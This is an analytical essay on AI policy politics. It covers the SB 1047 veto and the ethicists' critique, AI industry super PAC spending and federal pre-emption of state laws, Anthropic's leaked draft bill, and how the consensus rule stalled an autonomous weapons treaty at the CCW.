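| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
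| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

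Only one of the seven results on immediate harm suggests that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment. That experiment's published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

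This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes a reader stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants, who were in an online panel, read five short items once, and years of coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while legislative committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi did not study whether the ethicists helped opponents of regulation, which is a question about lobbyists and officials.

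There is a little evidence about legislatures. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. California's legislators evidently found time for both SB 1047 and these bills in one session, but they might have done more about present harms without the fight over SB 1047.

### The charge against the critics

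Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, made the charge a month before the veto. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, both of Georgetown University, wrote that "doomers" and "ethicists" were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. They blamed both camps. For the charge to hold against the ethicists in a particular case, four things must have happened:

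1. Opponents of regulation took up the ethicists' critique.
2. Officials heard it from those opponents.
3. It changed a decision.
4. Without it, the decision would have gone differently.

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence at any of these steps, because people can conclude independently that present problems matter more than future ones. Gebru and Torres had mocked effective altruists before Trump officials did so in 2026, but so had the founders of e/acc. Citations are better evidence, and the fight over SB 1047 produced many of them.

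### How the critique reached Sacramento

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, objecting that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). Her objection is very close to the ethicists' critique, but she cited the paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for her claim that the evidence of mass-casualty risks was weak.

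Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised Lofgren and complained that the bill neglected "misinformation, discrimination, and workforce displacement". The Chamber almost certainly copied her, because it also repeated a mistake of hers in nearly the same words. Lofgren had written that companies would have to follow guidance that NIST, the federal standards institute, had not yet produced. The Nation (2024) pointed out that the bill only told developers to consider such guidance, and that NIST had already begun to supply it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, which asked for a veto, also cited Lofgren's letter.

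Other opponents argued instead from technical scepticism about catastrophe, which doesn't require any concern about discrimination. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of industry and free-market groups, called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". It relied on the House members and on a study which concluded that language models can't acquire new skills by themselves.

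Some leading opponents of regulation dislike the ethicists. Arnold and Toner note that Marc Andreessen's manifesto lists "tech ethics" as an enemy alongside "existential risk". Torres (2023) recalls in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, adopting the critics' label either as a joke or with pride. Adam Thierer, the theorist of permissionless innovation, predicted in R Street Institute's *Washington's new AI push could be derailed by old social media fights* that the left would call AI "hopelessly biased", and he treated this as one half of a culture war. The first step therefore holds for some business lobbies, which took the critique from Lofgren, but not for accelerationists.

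The second step needs correcting, because officials heard the critique directly from the ethicists. On 19 August, Lofgren and another California Democrat, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. In a footnote, they cited Bender's October 2023 testimony and said it "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). In the next footnote, they cited a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, who has worked with Bender and Hanna, as evidence that AI safety researchers disagree about basic definitions. Mitchell and Bender had also briefed a Democratic caucus, according to Mitchell's speaking notes on Hugging Face.

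The critique seems to have passed from the ethicists to a sympathetic legislator, and then to business groups. The footnote shows that Lofgren and Eshoo used Bender's testimony, but not that it persuaded them. Members of the science committee had already complained to NIST in December 2023 that safety research was "often self-referential" (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). That was two months after Bender testified and two months before Wiener introduced his bill, so she may have influenced their view, or they may have invited her because they already held it. Attending the hearing is weak evidence of influence in any case. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, was a witness at the same hearing (House Science Committee, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, 2023), and nothing suggests that he adopted Bender's views.

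Bender made her comments before SB 1047 existed. She had asked for someone to be accountable whenever an automated system does harm, and the bill would have made developers more accountable, so Wiener could have quoted her too. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and new public reporting duties and said they would back a more targeted law, so they were not against regulation in general.

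### Whether it changed the governor's decision

Parts of Newsom's veto message resemble the critique. He praised other bills for dealing with "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, lost privacy and disruption to jobs, and he wanted rules to depend on how people use a system. But he did not cite the ethicists or Lofgren, and his worry about the dangers of smaller models suggests that he did not consider catastrophe a fantasy.

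Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" is closer to Lofgren's letters. She noticed the similarity herself, and in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) she recalled that she had asked for a framework based on empirical data. Her letters may well have had some influence on Newsom, a governor of her own party. But they also raised several objections besides the need for better evidence, and nothing public shows which of these arguments he found convincing.

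The fourth step is the weakest. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Google and more than 130 start-up founders had written to lawmakers, mostly to warn about lost innovation. Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill over its effect on open research. Eight House Democrats from California signed a letter to Newsom on 15 August. Lofgren and Eshoo gave many reasons that didn't come from the ethicists, including America's lead over China, the immaturity of safety tests and the case for leaving the subject to Congress. Their letter would have reached the same conclusion without the footnote about Bender. The present-harms argument may have made opposition more respectable for Democrats who didn't want to side with Meta, but that would be a small contribution to a veto with many other causes.

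### The opposite charge

Ethicists could reply that people who warn about extinction have helped deregulators more. If AI may soon be powerful enough to end civilisation, a government may conclude that it has to build the technology before its rivals do. Dario Amodei, a prominent believer in catastrophic risk, made this argument to Congress in person in 2023 when he warned against an American pause.

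A government can also use safety institutions to compete in the AI race. In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to use its AI Safety Institute to counter the threat from Chinese AI. But they wanted the institute to do more, which isn't deregulation, and knowing more about Chinese models could also help verify compliance with a treaty.

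This charge also fares badly under the four steps. Officials did hear that AI would be immensely powerful, but they heard it from investors and generals as well. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before most politicians had heard of p(doom). Warnings of extinction did not start the race, though they may have made it feel more urgent since then.

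### When the camps have worked together

SB 1047 also produced the best example of cooperation. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against election deepfakes and other present harms, had written the "Zero Trust AI Governance" proposals with AI Now and the privacy group EPIC. AI Now's Amba Kak cited the proposals in testimony to Congress (Kak, 2023). A year later, Accountable Tech asked Californians to phone their Assembly members in support of SB 1047 and urged Newsom to sign it. So one of AI Now's partners was on the same side as the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, while Lofgren was citing Bender against the bill.

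Joint statements are easier to arrange than joint campaigns. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a 2023 statement against AI harms that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, said at the time that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. The camps focused on present harms and on future hazards also both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025.

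Arnold and Toner list policies that each camp could support for its own reasons: more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI, independent audits, a public record of incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. Several match what the ethicists had asked for. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) proposed transparency and due diligence requirements to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the veto. Toner testified at the same hearing. Audits, for example, can check a hiring tool for bias and a frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons. Agreement is harder on a ban on superintelligence, because a legislator who doesn't think superintelligence is possible will see the ban as a waste of effort.

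The quarrel continued in 2026, when Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* criticised Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel with Max Tegmark on the existential threat of AI. Sanders is among the strongest supporters of limits in Congress, so an opponent of his bill might quote this criticism. If industry groups start doing so, it will be easier than it was in California to show that opponents of regulation use such critiques.

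### Records that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence about SB 1047 is in private files. Drafts and emails from the business lobbies would show whether any of their staff had read the ethicists or only Lofgren. Notes kept by the science committee's Democratic staff matter even more, because Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their conclusion was based "in no small part" on consulting those staff. If the notes from before October 2023 already contain the same objections, Bender supplied a citation for a view the staff held. She probably helped to form that view if the objections first appear in notes on her testimony.

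A historian studying the veto would want the analyses by Newsom's advisers, the drafts of his veto message and a list of the people he met. If an early draft focused on present harms and lawyers later rewrote it to focus on model size, that would be strong evidence for the third step.

The fourth step depends on interviews. An interviewer should ask each adviser separately why the governor vetoed the bill, and mention the ethicists only afterwards, because people readily agree with an explanation offered to them. The interviewer should then ask which objections Wiener would have had to resolve for the adviser to recommend signing. If several advisers independently named the neglect of present harms, the charge would be much more credible than it is now. If they named open models, the cost to California's companies or the wish to wait for Congress, the ethicists would have had little to do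 with the veto.

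## Industry coalitions and the contest over US law

The business groups that fought California's SB 1047 relied mostly on letters and lobbying. Since August 2025, AI investors and companies have also spent heavily on elections, and one of their main aims is to have Congress override state AI laws.

### Who pays to oppose binding rules

Trade associations still do much of the everyday lobbying. The US Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047. A company that belongs to such a group can resist a bill without signing a letter against it.

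The largest election spender is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Fortune (2025), it launched with $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it sees as holding the AI industry back. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose more bluntly as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

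Nearly all its money came from four people. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. The other donors, who include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway according to NOTUS, had given about $500,000 in total.

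The network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), whereas Citation Needed counts $80.8 million across the network's main committees. Part of the gap may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors.

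Meta runs its own political committees and concentrates on state elections. In 2025 it put $20 million into one for California and set up another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. It said inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation and investment.

### Money on the other side

Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stronger safeguards and has ties to three super PACs. One of these PACs raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Smaller groups that also support regulation include You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

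At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank and the Public First super PAC had less than $500,000. These balances overstate the gap between the two networks, because both move money between committees. Public First's network spent about $15 million on a single primary in June.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is the basis for federal pre-emption. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, called a floor, or a maximum that they may not, called a ceiling. A moratorium on state laws is an extreme kind of ceiling, because states have to stop regulating even if Congress does not replace their rules.

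Supporters of pre-emption say that a company can't sensibly build a different model for each of 50 states, so the strictest state ends up regulating the whole country. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, replies that states working separately will find solutions that a single regulator would miss. He wants a federal floor for dangers such as threats to national security. In its study of earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that differences between state laws rarely justified pre-emption unless the industry also formed a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier models fit that description better than, say, software that a school district buys.

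In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He objected that AI would change in much less than ten years and might leave regulators with no active oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He asked for a national transparency standard.

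On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise to shorten the moratorium had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Republicans then tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but most other bills need 60 votes. LawAI, a legal research institute, calculated that Republicans would therefore need the votes of seven Democratic senators, and predicted that Republicans would have to offer some real federal AI policy in exchange.

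President Trump tried another approach in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law, so he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

The White House also put pressure on legislators directly. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. The administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A letter has no legal force, but it can be enough to stop a bill when the legislators and the president belong to the same party. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

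### Pre-emption in exchange for federal rules

LawAI's prediction held up well in 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

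In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements, which increased with the size of the developer, included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. The Senate draft of September went further by adding a legal duty of care for AI companies, but it too would have overridden state laws.

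By December, Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act and the two rival bills all left stronger state laws in place. Supporters of limits had gained bargaining power, partly because Democrats had just won control of the next Congress. None of these bills has become law.

### Which status quo pre-emption defends

The 2025 moratorium would have protected the permissive status quo for developers by breaking with another norm, which is that states may regulate a new technology until Congress does.

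| Proposal | State rules | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models |
| FRONTIER Act, December 2026 version | Stronger ones survive | Outside testing; government may block unsafe models |

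When the Senate voted on the moratorium, neither California nor New York had a frontier law yet. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June, but the governor did not sign it until December, and California's bill became law in September. For frontier developers, the ban would mainly have kept new rules from taking effect, so its supporters were antipreneurs on AI safety, although they were also proposing a new division of power between Washington and the states.

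That description has become less accurate since California's law took effect in January 2026 and companies organised their reporting around it. Anyone who now wants to abolish the law without replacing it is trying to change an existing rule, even if the aim is to restore the earlier, permissive status quo. Supporters of a stricter federal replacement aren't defending that status quo.

The Carnegie Endowment's history also suggests why the timing of a moratorium matters. Congress has been most likely to regulate when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. A moratorium would have removed that fear before Congress had agreed on a federal law, giving companies less reason to accept one.

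### The primaries and the midterms

The most expensive fight over AI in the 2026 elections was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation elected.

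In November, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, its network spent the most on South Carolina's Senate election, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) estimates that spending at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan's article estimates it at $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

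Supporters of regulation had mixed results too. White's list includes these races:

- Colorado's 8th district: Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel.
- Alabama's 2nd district: Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary, and he lost in November.
- North Carolina's 1st district: Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her, and the Democrat, Don Davis, kept his seat.

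### Why results say little about the money

A super PAC can have a high success rate without changing any results if it mostly backs candidates who were already likely to win. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

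Defeats are also hard to interpret. If a super PAC's spending raised each candidate's chances from 50% to 60%, its candidates would win an average of 7.2 of 12 close races instead of six, and luck alone often makes a bigger difference than that.

Republicans in general also had a bad year. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counted at least seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, including South Carolina's. Graham might have lost by more without the AI money, or the money might have hurt her. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped Democrats.

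Some evidence suggests that the money became a liability. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about the technology industry's power in 136 federal and governors' races. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count reflects what Democratic strategists thought would work, not whether the advertisements were effective. But the industry seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the election that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

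Election results also don't measure deterrence. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might quietly drop a bill, and nobody would count that as a victory for Leading the Future. White thinks much of the crypto network's power came from this kind of fear and that its defeats have weakened it. The same may be true of AI political spending, but there is little direct evidence about which bills legislators decided not to write.

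### When a promise is a defensive concession

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The Seoul promises and the accord of September 2026 followed. A voluntary promise becomes a defensive concession when a company uses it to argue that a law is unnecessary.

In 2025, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies although no federal statute required them to, and he asked for a law requiring it. The White House presented the 2026 accord differently, with Vice-President Vance praising cooperation in place of regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all signed, so signing doesn't show whether a company wants the accord to lead to a law or to replace one.

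A weak law may be a more effective concession than a promise, because it lets legislators say they have dealt with the problem. In theory, it might also make products less safe.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer chooses a level of safety, *d*. The specialist can then raise it to a final level, *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. With an equal split and the simplest numbers, their profits are:

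developer: *s*/2 − *d*<sup>2</sup>

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)<sup>2</sup>

Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, the developer can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will have to do all the work and will still make a small profit. The developer's profit then rises to 0.2, while safety falls to 0.4.

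| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for the specialist's product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 for the specialist's product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this example, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire in this way however the two companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, and found backfiring in some of those too.

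The last row of the table shows that with suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and each earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation. They couldn't achieve this by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by adding less than it had promised. A law makes the promise credible, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

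The model assumes that companies always obey the law or leave the market, that there is only one developer, and that customers reward safety. It omits voluntary commitments and harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for regulating catastrophic risk. Laufer and colleagues' warning applies most directly to a law that regulates only the uses of AI, which is close to what Governor Newsom seemed to favour when he vetoed SB 1047. California's later law, SB 53, puts its duties on developers. In the example above, a minimum of up to 0.25 for the developer alone has no effect.

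### The Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
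- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Laboratories could pay them, but not according to the results.
- Federal law would override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He feared that Congress would pass it and then consider the subject closed.

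*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said a court should check the power to halt a model because officials could abuse that power, and that the government would keep its other national security powers. The thresholds came from California law. He also said Congress should pre-empt state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, but that some members wouldn't vote for a bill that placed no limits on regulation.

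Mowshowitz answered that officials must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He believes they already do this informally, and cites Anthropic's Fable 5. He also objected that the government's only source of information inside a laboratory might be an evaluator the laboratory chose, which seems the more serious flaw. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so the agencies had a reason to please the banks even though no fee depended on a particular rating.

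Cimino is right about California, but those thresholds were a compromise from an earlier time. Terms that would have been an advance in 2025 were weaker than the measures Congress was considering after the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm of September. Passing the draft in October would probably have been a defensive concession.

It is less clear whether Anthropic meant it as one. The company said the draft put proposals it had advocated since June into legal language. It said the draft left out newer ideas, such as Amodei's for pacing frontier development, because the company was still working out how to make them into policy. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also promised changes. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability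 to shut down a model. A company trying only to prevent regulation would be unlikely to give $20 million to a group that campaigns for more of it, though the gift also buys influence over what the regulation looks like.

### Why companies support some limits and resist others

Different rules impose different costs on different companies. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little if the law requires one, while its less careful rivals lose more. A government power to block models directly threatens the company's revenue. Separate state laws add to its legal costs even when it agrees with each of them. Anthropic can therefore consistently support disclosure rules, oppose a moratorium and want the courts to limit the government's power over its products.

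A company's leaders may also act separately from the company. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals, while OpenAI signed the September accord and its chief executive criticised AI money in politics. Meta accepts outside audits under the accord but pays to elect state politicians who favour lighter rules.

The companies give public-spirited reasons for all of this, such as innovation, national leadership, protection from abuse of power, or a strong national standard. The same policy often serves their commercial interests, so their statements don't show which motive is behind it. A better test is whether a company supports a limit that would burden it more than its competitors. Trahan's December bill comes close to such a test for Anthropic, because it is stricter than the company's October draft and leaves states free to go further.

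## How the consensus rule blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons

The main talks on an autonomous weapons treaty take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. A single government can therefore block a treaty there by objecting, whereas a company that opposes an AI law has to win over legislators or voters. In November 2026, most of the governments that took a position at a CCW conference in Geneva were willing to negotiate a binding treaty, but the conference ended without a mandate to do so.

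### How the convention works

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention whose restrictions are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as landmines or incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats.

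The group and the conferences both decide by consensus, which means that nobody votes and a text passes if no party objects. This is slightly easier to achieve than unanimity, because a government with doubts can stay silent. The rule covers meeting agendas as well as treaty content. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus at the CCW was once an aspiration and has become "a requirement without which action is impossible".

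### Why the rule favours the status quo

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player never makes change easier and often makes it harder, especially if the new player wants something very different from the others.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Possible texts range from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a complete ban), and each government prefers texts closer to its favourite point. A government whose favourite is 6 prefers any text above 0 to having no new rules. A government whose favourite is 1 accepts only texts below 2, because 2 is as far from its favourite as 0 is. If most governments favour 6, a majority vote can produce a 6. Under consensus, the government at 1 would block any text at 2 or above, and a single government at 0 would block every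 new rule.

The rule also puts nearly all the pressure to compromise on the supporters of a treaty. The governments at 6 would rather have a text at 1 than nothing, while a government at 0 loses nothing if the talks fail.

Even a very popular text can fail. Suppose each of the 128 parties independently accepts a text with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them accept is

0.99<sup>128</sup> ≈ 0.28.

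If each accepts with probability 0.95, all of them accept only about one time in 700.

Governments don't decide independently, though. The EU's 27 members try to coordinate, allies follow one another, and the drafters change a text to satisfy whoever objects. The calculation also assumes that Panama is as likely to object as Russia. Tsebelis points out that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no obstacle, so most of the 128 vetoes make little difference. The result depends on the few governments least likely to accept. When 125 parties are certain to accept and the other three each have an even chance of accepting, the text passes 12.5% of the time if those three decide independently and 50% of the time if they always act together.

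### The talks from 2013 to September 2026

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the next review conference, in December 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to negotiate one.

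In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, as the talks went on.

Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly near the end. In November 2025 Brazil and four other countries submitted a working paper on behalf of more than 40 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan (United Nations, 2025). According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. Part of the increase came from a group of African states.

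The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but only after cutting parts of the text. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. It also referred only to humanitarian law, while the earlier text had covered all international law.

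Meanwhile, disputes over procedure had taken up much of the time at the convention's annual meetings. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so they held the meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

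### What the objectors argue

Russia contends that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, the legal news service Jurist reports. That law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants new rules, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know roughly where a weapon will strike can't judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Russia could answer that existing law already forbids such a commander to launch it. That may be correct, but governments disagree about how much control the law demands, and a treaty could settle the question.

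Another objection is that nobody has agreed what an autonomous weapon is. Reaching Critical Will recorded Israel arguing at the group's 2017 meeting that defining these weapons was too difficult at that stage. But states can ask for a definition without meaning to obstruct. Argentina wanted a precise one, Italy thought one was central to the group's work, and Ireland called the need for a working definition urgent. Sweden warned that a technical definition would be awkward because the technology also has civilian uses. The question remained unresolved during the 2024 talks, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

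Autonomous weapons are hard to define because autonomy is something a weapon does, not a type of weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself might fall under the same definition as a drone that hunts people. Supporters of a treaty would start with a broad definition, ban some of the weapons it covers and restrict the rest. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The ship's gun would then be restricted rather than banned. The definition would matter less under this approach, but governments would still have to agree on what "adequately" means.

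In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States argued that autonomy may reduce civilian harm, for example through munitions that disable themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby. Machines also don't panic or take revenge. Supporters of a treaty can reply that many of these benefits don't require a weapon to choose its own targets, since a person can approve a strike by a precise missile. Armed forces hold most of the evidence on whether autonomous weapons spare civilians in practice.

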